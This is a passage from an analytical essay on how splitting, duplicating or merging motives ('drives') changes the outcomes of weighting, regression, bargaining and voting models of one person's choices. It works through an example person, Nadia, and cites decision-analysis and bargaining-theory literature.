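Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes come to mind more easily and seem more prominent when the tree lists them explicitly. Pöyhönen and two colleagues give a different explanation in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*. They found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. In their view, people's numbers mostly reflect the order of importance rather than the full strength of their preferences, and the analyst then rescales the numbers to add up to one.

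Splitting a drive can change its total weight when the weights depend only on the order of importance. Suppose the least important drive gets one point, the next two, and so on. Nadia's considered weights are 40% for Achievement, 32% for Company and 28% for Rest, so Achievement gets three points out of six, or 50%. If the modeller lists Achievement under two names and she gives each 20%, both rank below Company and Rest. Together they get three points out of ten, or 30%. But if Achievement had been her least important drive, the split would have raised its share from one point in six to three in ten. Nadia is consistent in both cases. Pöyhönen makes the same point about real methods of this kind.

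Methods that allow any number have a related problem, because people tend to choose numbers in even steps from wherever the questions start. In one common method, the person gives 10 to the least important attribute and works up, while in another they give 100 to the most important and work down. Pöyhönen describes someone who, for the same four attributes, would use 10, 20, 40 and 70 in the first method and 70, 80, 90 and 100 in the second. When the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the most important attribute gets 50% by the first method and 29% by the second.

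People also answer questions about importance without considering how much the options differ. Pöyhönen's example is a person who says that salary is the most important thing in a job, but wouldn't take a worse job for ten Finnish marks more. If Nadia's options hardly differ in how much money they bring, Money should have a small weight on Saturday, however much she cares about money in general. A modeller who splits Achievement into Money and Mastery, and asks her how important each is, may get large weights for both even if her options hardly differ in either.

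Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a third explanation. They suppose that people start by dividing the weight equally within each branch of the tree, then adjust it towards their real preferences, but not far enough. They tested this on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the economic and environmental attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee did this twice, once with a single list and once with a hierarchy. The differences between the two sets of answers were consistent with the model, which Jacobi and Hobbs then used to estimate each person's weights without the bias.

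A simple version of the idea is that a motive with *k* of the *n* entries gets a stated total of

a · k/n + (1 − a) · W,

where W is the weight the person would give after full reflection, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the pull of the equal division. The next table gives Achievement's share when its considered weight is 40% and Company and Rest have 30% each.

| Division | Equal default | Stated weight, a = 1/2 | Considered weight |
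|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| Achievement under two names | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Achievement under three names | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Merger of Company and Rest | 50% | 45% | 40% |

When Company and Rest have equal weights, Work overtakes Friends once Achievement's share exceeds 47%. Listing Achievement under a second name is enough to put Work ahead with equal default weights, but it takes a third name with stated weights.

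To correct the bias, the modeller asks Nadia for weights twice, first with Achievement under one name and then under two. Her total weight for Achievement rises by about 8 points, from 37% to 45%. Equal default weights would have raised it by 17, so *a* is about one half, and solving the formula for W gives 40%. Once the modeller knows *a*, the same correction works on every entry, including copies that the modeller hasn't noticed. This assumes that Nadia divides her 40% between the two names. If she doesn't realise that they mean the same thing and gives each the full 40%, the correction won't help.

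### Evidence from probability judgements

The same bias appears when people judge how likely things are. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies in which judged probabilities were biased towards an even spread over whichever events the analyst had listed. Like Jacobi and Hobbs, they propose that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. They also found that the results couldn't be fully explained by events seeming likelier because a list brings them to mind. This is some evidence against Weber and colleagues' interpretation, although judging a probability is a different task from weighting a goal.

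The splitting bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it, so training in the method seems a weak remedy. Pöyhönen found that learning the method could reduce the bias, but her groups were small and she calls the result very preliminary.

If knowledge of the subject helps, people might do fairly well with their own motives. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that when people divided up money or planned what to consume, the grouping of the options had less influence on those with stronger or more accessible preferences. Nadia's weights are therefore likely to be most reliable for motives she has often acted on, and least reliable for a motive she had never thought about until the modeller named it.

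Another remedy is to use the same number of cases in every question. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) models a judged probability as a mixture of the person's support for an event and a term for prior belief. If every question has two cases, a prior split evenly between them always contributes the same amount, so the modeller can subtract it.

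Suppose the modeller asks Nadia how much weight each drive deserves against everything else she wants. If *a* is one half, she answers 45% for Achievement and 40% each for Company and Rest, which add up to 125%. In the simple model, three such answers exceed 100% by half of *a*, so the modeller can infer from the 25-point excess that *a* is one half. Correcting each answer for this value of *a* gives weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The modeller needs only one list of drives to do this.

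Evidence from real decisions is more recent than the experiments. Pöyhönen observed in 1998 that nobody had reported the bias in an actual application, partly because nobody had checked for it. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy cases and found that the hierarchy's structure can substantially influence the weights. Pöyhönen recommends that the analyst split an attribute during the interview, show the person any inconsistency and ask them to resolve it. For Nadia, this would mean asking whether "success" is something she wants in addition to achievement.

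### Fitting weights to choices

A modeller can also avoid asking about weights and work backwards from what the person does. Suppose the modeller records many occasions on which Nadia compared two options. Let x be how much more the first option gives Achievement than the second, and let y be how strongly she preferred it, after allowing for her other drives. *Least squares* picks the weight w that makes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − wx)², as small as possible. The answer is

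w = Σxy / Σx².

If the modeller lists Achievement twice, the prediction becomes (w₁ + w₂)x. As in Harsanyi's theorem, only the total matters, so weights of 3 and −2 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Least squares gives the two entries the same total weight as it gave the single entry, so the weights are additive even when nobody has noticed the copy.

When two drives are near-duplicates, the data determine their separate weights only through the small differences between the drives. On Nadia's table, Work beats Friends by 8 points for Achievement and 7 for Recognition, and it beats Stay in by 10 and 8. If her preferences for Work over Friends and Stay in have strengths of 7.5 and 9, each drive has a weight of 0.5. If the first strength is 8 instead, Achievement's weight becomes −0.17 and Recognition's becomes 1.33, while their total only rises from 1 to 1.17.

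When two drives vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in either weight is 1/√(2(1 − ρ)) times the typical error in the sum of the two weights, so at a correlation of 0.98 it is five times as large. This has little effect on predictions as long as future options serve both drives about equally. But if Nadia is offered a job with a grand title but no work, which serves Recognition and not Achievement, the prediction depends almost entirely on the unreliable separate weights.

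### Penalties that count copies

Statisticians often stabilise such weights by penalising large ones. A *ridge* penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity being minimised, where λ is a number the modeller chooses. A *lasso* penalty uses the sum of the absolute values instead. Both keep the weights from taking extreme values like 3 and −2, but with ridge the result again depends on the number of entries.

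To see why, suppose Achievement has *k* identical copies with a total weight of W. The data depend only on W. For a given W, the squared weights have the smallest sum when each copy gets W/k, and the penalty is then k · λ(W/k)², or λW²/k. The copies together pay only a *k*th of what one entry with the same total would pay. The modeller therefore minimises Σ(y − Wx)² + (λ/k)W², which gives

W = Σxy / (Σx² + λ/k).

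If Σxy, Σx² and λ are all 10, the total weight is 0.50 for one copy, 0.67 for two and 0.80 for four. It approaches the unpenalised value of 1 as the number of copies grows.

Adding copies doesn't lower the lasso penalty, because the absolute values of positive weights add up to W however the modeller divides them. The total weight is (Σxy − λ/2)/Σx², which is 0.50 with the same numbers whether there is one copy or four. Like least squares, the lasso doesn't determine how the total is divided between exact copies.

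If the parts instead keep their smaller utilities, each must have the original's full weight, so the penalty grows with the number of parts. The next table shows Achievement's total influence on the prediction, where 1 is its influence without a penalty.

| Entries for Achievement | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two exact copies | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
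| Four exact copies | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two halves | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Four quarters | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

With a lasso penalty, splitting Achievement into halves removes it from the model. Modellers often rescale every variable to the same spread before applying a penalty, which turns the halves back into full copies. The lasso then gives Achievement a weight of 0.50 again, and ridge gives it 0.67.

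A ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero. The sum of four independent weights has four times the variance of a single weight, so a modeller who lists a motive four times implicitly assumes that it is likely to be stronger. This assumption matters less as data accumulate. With ten times as many observations of the same kind, the ridge totals for one, two and four copies are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98. Equal default weights do not improve with more data because they are not estimated from data.

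Multiplying each copy's penalty by *k* would also remove the effect, but the modeller would then need to know which entries are copies. For near-duplicates, the correction would have to depend on how similar the drives are.

### How many selves the choices reveal

Fitted weights can also be biased by how the options were listed when the person chose. Fox and colleagues found that people dividing money among beneficiaries tended to spread it over whatever groups they were shown. Someone who divides a donation equally among four arts charities and one hospital gives the arts 80%. A modeller who fitted weights to that donation would conclude that the person cares four times as much about the arts, when the list may simply have included more arts charities.

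Choices that depend on the menu are also a problem for the weighted sum itself. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, a machine-learning paper on predicting what people pick online, point out that a sum with fixed weights always satisfies the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that removing an option the person wouldn't have chosen can't change the prediction. If Nadia sees her friends when all three options are open, but goes to work when she can't stay in, no fixed weights fit her choices, however many drives the modeller lists. If her choices never depend on the menu in this way, one drive fits them as well as fifty, because any weighted sum of utilities is itself a utility function.

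To fit choices that violate IIA, researchers let the rule for combining the selves' utilities depend on which options are available. Ambrus and Rozen study a broad class of such models and prove that the number of selves needed to explain a person's choices grows at most linearly with the number of IIA violations. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, the working paper behind their article, shows that if rescaling all the selves' utilities together never changes the choice, each violation requires at most five extra selves, apart from exceptional cases.

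The proof, as Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it, mainly uses small groups of selves that each affect one choice and cancel out elsewhere. For Nadia, the modeller would construct up to five selves whose combined utilities favour Work over Friends when only those two are available, but are tied when Stay in is also available. One more self ranks Friends first and accounts for the rest of her behaviour, so six selves are enough. If she violated IIA on a second menu, the modeller could add another group of five.

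With three options, Nadia can commit at most two violations, because only the two pairs that include her choice from the full menu can contradict that choice. Eleven selves can therefore explain anything she might do, so a modeller who allows that many learns nothing from finding that the model fits.

If the modeller limits the number of selves to *n*, the theorem guarantees an explanation only for choices with up to (n − 1)/5 violations. Even one violation requires six selves for the guarantee, so a three-self model might not fit her. It could still fit, because the theorem gives a number of selves that is always enough, and particular choices may need fewer.

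The extra selves also bear little resemblance to motives. Nobody would recognise five drives that together favour Nadia going to work when she can't stay in and otherwise cancel one another out. Rosenfeld and colleagues aim only for accurate predictions, so this isn't a problem for them. In their analysis, adding score functions (their counterpart of selves) lets the model capture more violations but makes it harder to learn from a limited number of choices. A modeller could choose the number of selves by testing which model best predicts choices left out of the fitting. But that number would tend to grow as the modeller observed more choices, even if Nadia's motives stayed the same.

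## Bargaining between drives

When the drives on a committee trade away their vetoes, they have to divide the gains from the deal. Bargaining theory offers several rules for this, and economists have asked since the 1970s how splitting one bargainer into two, or merging two into one, affects the results.

### Four solutions

A bargaining problem consists of the utilities the drives could reach together and a *disagreement point*, which is the utility each drive gets if they fail to agree. A drive's *gain* from an agreement is its utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point.

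Suppose Nadia has 12 free hours to divide between only two drives, Achievement and Rest. Each drive's utility is the number of hours it gets. If the drives can't agree, she wastes the hours and both get 0.

The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. If Achievement gets x hours and Rest gets the remaining 12 − x, the product is x(12 − x), which is largest at 6 hours each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only this solution meets. Rescaling one bargainer's utilities must not change the agreement. No other agreement may be better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an agreement that the bargainers would not have chosen must not change the result. Because of the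 first condition, the modeller doesn't need to compare a point of Achievement with a point of Rest.

The *weighted Nash solution* raises each drive's gain to the power of that drive's weight before multiplying the gains together. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015) describes it for any number of players, with weights that add up to 1. Anbarci and Sun credit the idea to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972. When drives divide hours as Nadia's do, each drive's share of the hours equals its share of the total weight.

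*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution for two bargainers, which gives each the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. Achievement and Rest could each have had all 12 hours, so each gets half. The *egalitarian solution* gives every drive the same gain, so the modeller must be able to compare their utilities. When no agreement makes the fractions or gains exactly equal, the versions used here pick the agreement with the highest minimum fraction or gain, which is maximin with a different starting point.

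All four solutions give Nadia 6 hours of work and 6 of rest, provided both drives have the same weight.

### Copies, halves and parts

Now the modeller lists Achievement twice. An hour of work benefits both copies, so the product becomes x²(12 − x), which is largest when x is 8. Nadia works for 8 hours and rests for 4.

At 6 hours each, moving a minute from rest to work raises Achievement's utility by the same percentage as it lowers Rest's, so the product stays level. With two copies of Achievement, the same move raises two utilities by that percentage and lowers only one, so the product rises. The product is highest when moving a minute lowers Rest's utility by twice the percentage that it raises each copy's, which happens at 8 hours of work and 4 of rest. With *m* copies, Achievement gets *m*/(*m* + 1) of the day.

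This is also what the weighted solution gives when Achievement has a weight of 2/3 and Rest has 1/3. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the match is general. The solutions that meet all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those that arise from the ordinary Nash solution by replicating the players. This gave economists a way to interpret unequal bargaining power, since a player with twice the weight bargains like two identical players. It also means that accidentally duplicating a drive in a model doubles its bargaining power. As with a weighted sum, dividing the original drive's weight between the two copies prevents this, because the product doesn't change.

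The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions need no such remedy, because duplicating a drive does not change them. A second copy of Achievement has the same utility and the same maximum as the first, so 6 hours each still equalises both the drives' gains and the fractions of their maximum gains.

The result changes if the parts compete for hours. Suppose the modeller splits Achievement into Money, which is satisfied by overtime, and Mastery, which is satisfied by piano practice, and an hour spent on one does nothing for the other. Each of the three drives could now get at most 12 hours, and every unweighted solution gives each of them 4. Achievement's two parts together get 8 hours, as its two copies did under the Nash solution.

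*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) distinguishes replication in Kalai's sense from replication in which the replicas can divide the original player's payoff among themselves however they like. Only the second affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In *Replication invariance on NTU games*, Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001) call these non-conflictual and conflictual replication, and extend both to games in which some of the players can reach agreements without the others.

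The next table gives Nadia's hours of work and rest under each solution. In the row for the near-duplicate, Recognition gets 0.9 from an hour of work and 0.1 from an hour of rest.

| Division of Achievement | Nash | Weighted Nash, sharing the weight | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drive | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Exact duplicate | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 7.8, 4.2 | 5.7, 6.3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
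| Two identical halves | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |
| Money and Mastery, separate hours | 8, 4 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

Identical halves each get half a point from an hour of work, so the egalitarian solution needs 8 hours of work to bring each half up to Rest's 4 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change when a drive is copied or halved, because it doesn't depend on how strong a drive is. For example, doubling Rest's utilities wouldn't give Rest any more time.

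### When drives merge

John Harsanyi noticed that people who join forces can do worse than they would have done separately, which is called the *joint-bargaining paradox*. If three people bargain over a pie and must all agree, the Nash solution gives each a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one (the last row of the table, read backwards), the pair and the third person each get half, so the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

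The pair loses because each of the three bargainers had a veto, and merging leaves the two with one veto between them. For Nadia, merging Money and Mastery into Achievement cuts work from 8 hours to 6. If the bargainers were people, a modeller could count them and call the merger a mistake, but with drives it is equally possible that listing Money and Mastery separately was the mistake and that 8 hours was too many.

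Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They apply Nash's solution across the groups and then within each, so each member of the pair gets a quarter of the pie. They accept the paradox when nobody gets anything without everyone's agreement, but show that forming a coalition can benefit its members in other situations. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved that several ways of valuing players in more general games reduce to this same solution for bargaining between groups, so the result doesn't depend on one particular definition.

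In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues show that two players on the same side can increase their bargaining power by merging. Their example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets.

The same can happen to drives. Suppose Money bargains with Rest over Saturday, and Mastery bargains with Company over Sunday. Money and Mastery each have a utility equal to the square root of their share of the day, so they value the first hours most, while Rest and Company value every hour equally. Under the Nash solution, Money and Mastery each get a third of their day. Now suppose a single drive, Achievement, bargains for both, with a utility equal to the square root of its total share. If it treats the other day's agreement as settled in each bargain, it gets 46% of each day. It can hold out for more because failing to agree about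 one day would still leave it with its share of the other.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, leave the effect of size open. From a consistency condition and several others, they derive a family of solutions in which a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of zero or more. When two of the three people merge, their share of the pie is

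2^α / (2^α + 1).

With α = 0, the pair counts as one bargainer and gets half. With α = 1, it counts as two and keeps its two thirds, so the paradox disappears. With α = 2, merging raises its share to four fifths.

Each value of α causes trouble for a modeller who doesn't know how many drives there are. If α is 1, grouping Money and Mastery makes no difference, but adding a third name for the same motive increases the group's power because it counts as another member. If α is 0, adding names within a group changes nothing, but putting one of them in a new group changes the result. Values between 0 and 1 produce both effects in a weaker form.

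### Why additive weights are not enough

Sharing the weight worked in every row of the table except the near-duplicate's, but it worked for Money and Mastery partly by luck. An hour of overtime is exactly as bad for Rest as an hour of practice, so it makes no difference which part of Achievement is satisfied.

The weighted product has a simple property that shows what happens in general. A small change of plan alters the product by a percentage, which is the sum over all drives of the drive's weight times the percentage change in its gain. Suppose a drive with weight w and gain g splits into parts with weights w₁ and w₂, whose gains g₁ and g₂ add up to g. The parts respond to every small change as the whole did if

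w₁/g₁ = w₂/g₂ = w/g.

So the parts' weights must add up to w, and each must be proportional to the gain that part gets in the original agreement. Exact copies need only the correct total, because a change of plan raises or lowers all their gains by the same percentage.

Nadia's full table shows the difference. She can divide the day between Work, Friends and Stay in, and each option contributes utility in proportion to the time she spends on it. Each drive's disagreement utility is its lowest utility among the three options. The next table gives the Nash solution as rounded percentages of the day, in the order Work, Friends, Stay in.

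| Division | Every entry has weight 1 | Total weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 17, 81, 2 | 17, 81, 2 |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | 38, 60, 2 | 17, 81, 2 |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 41, 53, 5 | 22, 71, 7 |
| Component split (Money, Mastery) | 39, 57, 3 | 23, 68, 9 |
| Merger of Company and Rest | 38, 62, 0 | 17, 83, 0 |

Adding a second copy of Achievement sent Nadia to work under the equal sum. Under Nash bargaining, it doubles her working time but still leaves most of the day for friends, because bargaining produces a compromise between the drives instead of selecting the single option with the highest total. The modeller can also merge Company and Rest by either adding or averaging their utilities without changing the result, since the Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities.

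The component split changes the result even when Money and Mastery share Achievement's weight equally. Money gains nothing from seeing friends, so it strongly favours hours at work, whereas Achievement could be content with a little of both. Weights of 0.31 for Money and 0.69 for Mastery would restore the original result, because the two benefited in those proportions under the original agreement. But the modeller can calculate these weights only after solving the problem with Achievement undivided.

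Splitting a drive may also change the disagreement point. Rest's lowest utility is 1, but if the modeller splits it into Sleep and Fun as before, each part's lowest utility is 0, so their gains add up to more than Rest's did. Using an actual outcome, such as a wasted day, as the disagreement point avoids this problem.

### One wish to play, or five

An online post about bargaining within one person describes a larger case. Someone gives a weight of 2/3 to altruism and 1/3 to playing video games, and might be in any of five situations. Time spent on altruistic work does one unit of good in situation 1, two in situation 2, and so on up to five. The person must decide in advance what share of their time to spend on altruistic work in each situation.

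If play is a single drive, its utility is the total time spent playing across all five situations. The weighted Nash solution then has the person play all the time in situations 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three, so altruism gains 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 and play gains 2. This solution is optimal because slightly more work in situation i produces a proportional change in the weighted product of 2/3 × i/12 − 1/3 × 1/2 per unit of work. This change is negative for i = 1 and 2, zero for i = 3, and positive for i = 4 and 5.

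The post then objects that a single drive misrepresents the wish to play, because a person's playful side wants to play here and now. Given the choice beforehand, it would prefer a smaller amount of play spread evenly over the five situations to a larger amount concentrated in two. The post therefore replaces the single drive with five local ones, each with a weight of 1/15 and concerned only with its own situation.

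The result changes, although the five weights still add up to 1/3. In situation i, a little more work now adds 2/3 × i/10, because altruism's gain is 10 in the new agreement. The extra work also subtracts 1/15 divided by the share of time left for play. These amounts are equal when the share left for play is 1/i, so in situations 1 to 5 the person works for 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time.

| Who bargains | Share of time at work, situations 1 to 5 | Gain for altruism | Total play |
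|---|---|---|---|
| One altruism drive, one play drive | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 |
| One altruism drive, five play drives | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |
| Five altruism drives, five play drives | 2/3 in every situation | 10 | 1.67 |

Additive weights can't prevent the change, because they fix only the total weight of the five drives. A single play drive will give up play in situation 5 to get play in situation 1, where play takes a fifth as much from altruism. The drive for situation 5 won't make that exchange, because it gets nothing from play in situation 1. The original agreement gave play everything in two situations and nothing in three. By the condition above, weights of 1/6, 1/6, 0, 0 and 0 would preserve it, but they would give the last three drives no influence.

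In this case, one play drive and five describe the person differently, and the post's question about spreading play evenly is a way to find out which description is accurate. A modeller could test Achievement the same way, by finding out whether more money would compensate Nadia for learning less. If it would, the parts' utilities add up and a single drive describes her well, but if it wouldn't, adding them misdescribes her whatever the weights. A single play drive would give the same result as the five if its utility were the geometric mean of the five shares, so the number of drives isn't itself the problem.

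### Bargaining between moral theories

Writers on moral uncertainty have applied the same solutions to moral theories, with credences as weights. In the version that Kaczmarek and colleagues defend, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. The representatives may make contracts, and if they don't, each spends its share as it likes. For example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming children abroad and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens nearby. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

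Splitting the deworming theory into two versions with 30% credence each changes nothing here, because both would still spend their money on deworming. When the choice is between separate options, the representatives draw lots with chances equal to their credences, and a split like this one doesn't change each option's odds of being chosen.

Contracts are more vulnerable to splitting. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash solution to decide which contract the representatives sign. They note that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt use the weighted one in an earlier account, and call the difference unimportant for their purposes, but it matters once theories split. In one of their illustrations, option A gives two bargainers gains of 4 each, and option B gives them 2 and 6. The Nash solution picks A, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. If the second theory is split into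 two versions with the same values, the products become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, so the solution switches to B. In the weighted solution, the two versions share the second theory's credence, and A wins with or without the split.

The damage is limited, though, because a representative accepts an agreement only if it prefers it to the disagreement point, which depends on credences, not on the number of representatives. However many versions of a theory the modeller lists, they can take only the gains from cooperation. In the bargain over Nadia's 12 hours, both drives would have got nothing without an agreement, so Rest had no guaranteed minimum, and enough copies of Achievement could have taken nearly all 12 hours.

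Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss at more length how finely to divide a person's decisions, using a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If the theories bargain over both choices together, each gives up the choice that matters less to it in return for the other, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and both choices come out at 50–50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*, and object that any scope short of a plan for the person's whole life seems arbitrary.

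Splitting each theory by decision has the same effect as bargaining over each decision separately. Suppose both choices stay in one bargain, but the modeller splits each theory into a part concerned only with the killing and a part concerned only with the money, each with half of the theory's credence. No part gains from trading one choice for the other, so the result is again 50–50 on both. The last row of the table on work and play shows the same equivalence. With five altruism drives and five play drives, the person works two thirds of the time in every situation, as they would if altruism and play bargained separately in each one.

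Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both her choices at once, so the theories should bargain over both, which yields the better outcome. This is a sensible limit on what a bargain covers, but it doesn't determine how many bargainers there should be. The work-and-play test helps somewhat for moral theories. Total utilitarianism by definition accepts a small loss in one place for a large gain in another, so splitting it by decision misrepresents it. A rule against killing allows less trading of this kind, and a part of common-sense morality concerned only with the killing may describe some people's convictions quite accurately.

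### Votes in a negotiation

Splitting a drive can change the result even when its parts divide its votes between them, if each part negotiates as a unit, like a party in a parliament. The *Shapley–Shubik index* measures the effect. In its model, the parties join a coalition one at a time in a random order, and the coalition wins when its votes reach a quota. The party whose votes bring the coalition to the quota is *pivotal*, and a party's power is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

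Suppose Achievement, Company and Rest have 2 votes each. By symmetry, each has a power of 1/3, whatever the quota. The modeller then splits Achievement into Money and Mastery, which have 1 vote each and negotiate separately. The four drives can join in 24 different orders.

| Quota (out of 6 votes) | Orders in which Money or Mastery is pivotal | Their combined power | Achievement's power before the split |
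|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, all four drives must agree, so the last one to join is pivotal. Two of the four come from Achievement, so the split has given Achievement a second veto, as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

With a quota of 5, a coalition needs both Company and Rest but only one of Achievement's parts, Money or Mastery. Before the split, nothing could pass without Achievement. Now Company and Rest can make Money and Mastery compete to join them. Each part is pivotal only if it joins third and the other part joins last.

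With a simple majority of 4, the two effects cancel out, but they may not with other weights. The effect of merging Money and Mastery also depends on the quota. Voting as one would double their power at a quota of 5 and cut it by a third at a quota of 6.

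## Aggregating in groups and merging drives

Grouping drives can reverse even a simple majority vote. Suppose a person with nine drives is deciding whether to take a job abroad (A) or stay at home (B). Four drives favour A and five favour B, so B wins. To simplify the model, a modeller sorts the drives into three groups, takes a majority vote within each group, and then counts each group's result as one vote.

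| Group | Votes of its drives | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Career | A, A, B | A |
| Adventure | A, A, B | A |
| Home | B, B, B | B |

A now wins by 2 to 1. These nine drives can be sorted into three groups of three in 280 ways, and A wins in 60 of them. More layers make the problem worse. With 27 drives in nine groups of three, and those groups combined into three larger groups, eight drives can outvote the other nineteen.

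The internal vote reduces both a 2–1 result and a 3–0 result to a single vote. Giving each group three votes, one per member, doesn't help, because A then wins by 6 to 3. The modeller has to keep the size of each majority. If a vote for A scores 1 and a vote for B scores 0, the group averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Their average is 4/9, which is the share of the nine drives that favour A, so B wins whether or not the drives are grouped.

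### Means that survive grouping

Other means besides the arithmetic mean also work. In 1930 Kolmogorov and Nagumo each published a theorem that identifies all of them. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns a mean to any list of numbers, however long. *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?* (2020) states the theorem with five conditions that the rule must meet.

- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the values never makes the mean jump.
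- *Symmetry*: the order of the values doesn't matter.
- *Strict increase*: raising any one value raises the mean.
- *Reflexivity*: if all the values are equal, the mean equals them.
- *Replacement*: if some of the values have the mean x, replacing each of those values with x leaves the overall mean the same.

A rule meets all five exactly when there is a continuous, strictly increasing function f such that

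M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹( (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n ).

The rule converts each value with f, takes the ordinary average and converts the result back. *Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions* (2014) also allows f to be strictly decreasing, but this adds no new means, because f and −f give the same mean.

| f(x) | Mean | Mean of 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| x | Arithmetic | 5 |
| log x | Geometric | 4 |
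| −1/x | Harmonic | 3.2 |
| x² | Quadratic | 5.83 |

All four are *power means*, which use a power of x for f, or log x in the geometric case.

The geometric mean shows how f arises from the replacement condition. Suppose all values lie between 1 and 16. A list with three 1s and one 16 has a geometric mean of 2, and a list with one 1 and three 16s has a geometric mean of 8. The mean of 2 and 8 stays the same if each is repeated four times. By the replacement condition, the four 2s can then become three 1s and a 16, and the four 8s can become a 1 and three 16s. This gives four 1s and four 16s, whose mean is 4. Under any rule that meets the conditions, each value likewise corresponds to some share of 16s in a list of 1s and 16s. The function f converts a value into its share, and the mean of several values is the value whose share is the average of their shares.

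Under the replacement condition, a merged drive must keep the combined weight of its members. The group's mean replaces each member's value, so a group of three counts three times. This is why Nadia's Leisure drive, which had the averaged utilities of Company and Rest, needed a weight of 2. It also explains the joint-bargaining paradox. Maximising the Nash product also maximises the geometric mean of the gains, so a merged pair with the geometric mean of its members' gains and a weight of 2 would keep its two thirds of the pie.

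The modeller must also use the same f inside the groups as across them. Suppose three drives get 9, 1 and 4 from a concert and 4, 4 and 3 from a walk, and the modeller compares geometric means. The walk wins, because its product is 48 and the concert's is 36. Now suppose the modeller merges the first two drives by their arithmetic mean and counts the merged drive twice, to keep its full weight. The concert's values become 5, 5 and 4, with a product of 100, and the concert wins. Merging by the geometric mean instead gives the concert 3, 3 and 4, so its product stays at 36 and the walk still wins.

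Later work has shortened the list of conditions. *Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions* shows that reflexivity is redundant in Kolmogorov's version. *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (Kiss and Shulman, 2026) proves that strictly increasing, symmetric means that satisfy replacement must be continuous.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) treats the requirement of strict increase as a limitation, however, because some useful means are increasing but not strictly so. One is the minimum, which maximin uses. It meets the replacement condition, since replacing every value in a group with the group's lowest doesn't change the overall lowest value. Maximin is also duplicate-proof, so a modeller who merges drives by their minimum doesn't need to keep track of weights.

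Hurwicz's rule is duplicate-proof too, but it fails the replacement condition. With α = 1/2, the values 0, 10 and 4 score 5. If the modeller merges the first two into a drive with the value 5 and counts it twice, the list becomes 5, 5 and 4, which scores 4.5.

The rule also fails a weaker requirement, which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) study in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*. The requirement is that if two experts, either of which may be a group, both prefer x to y, then the expert made by combining them must also prefer x to y. The table applies this requirement to four drives in two groups.

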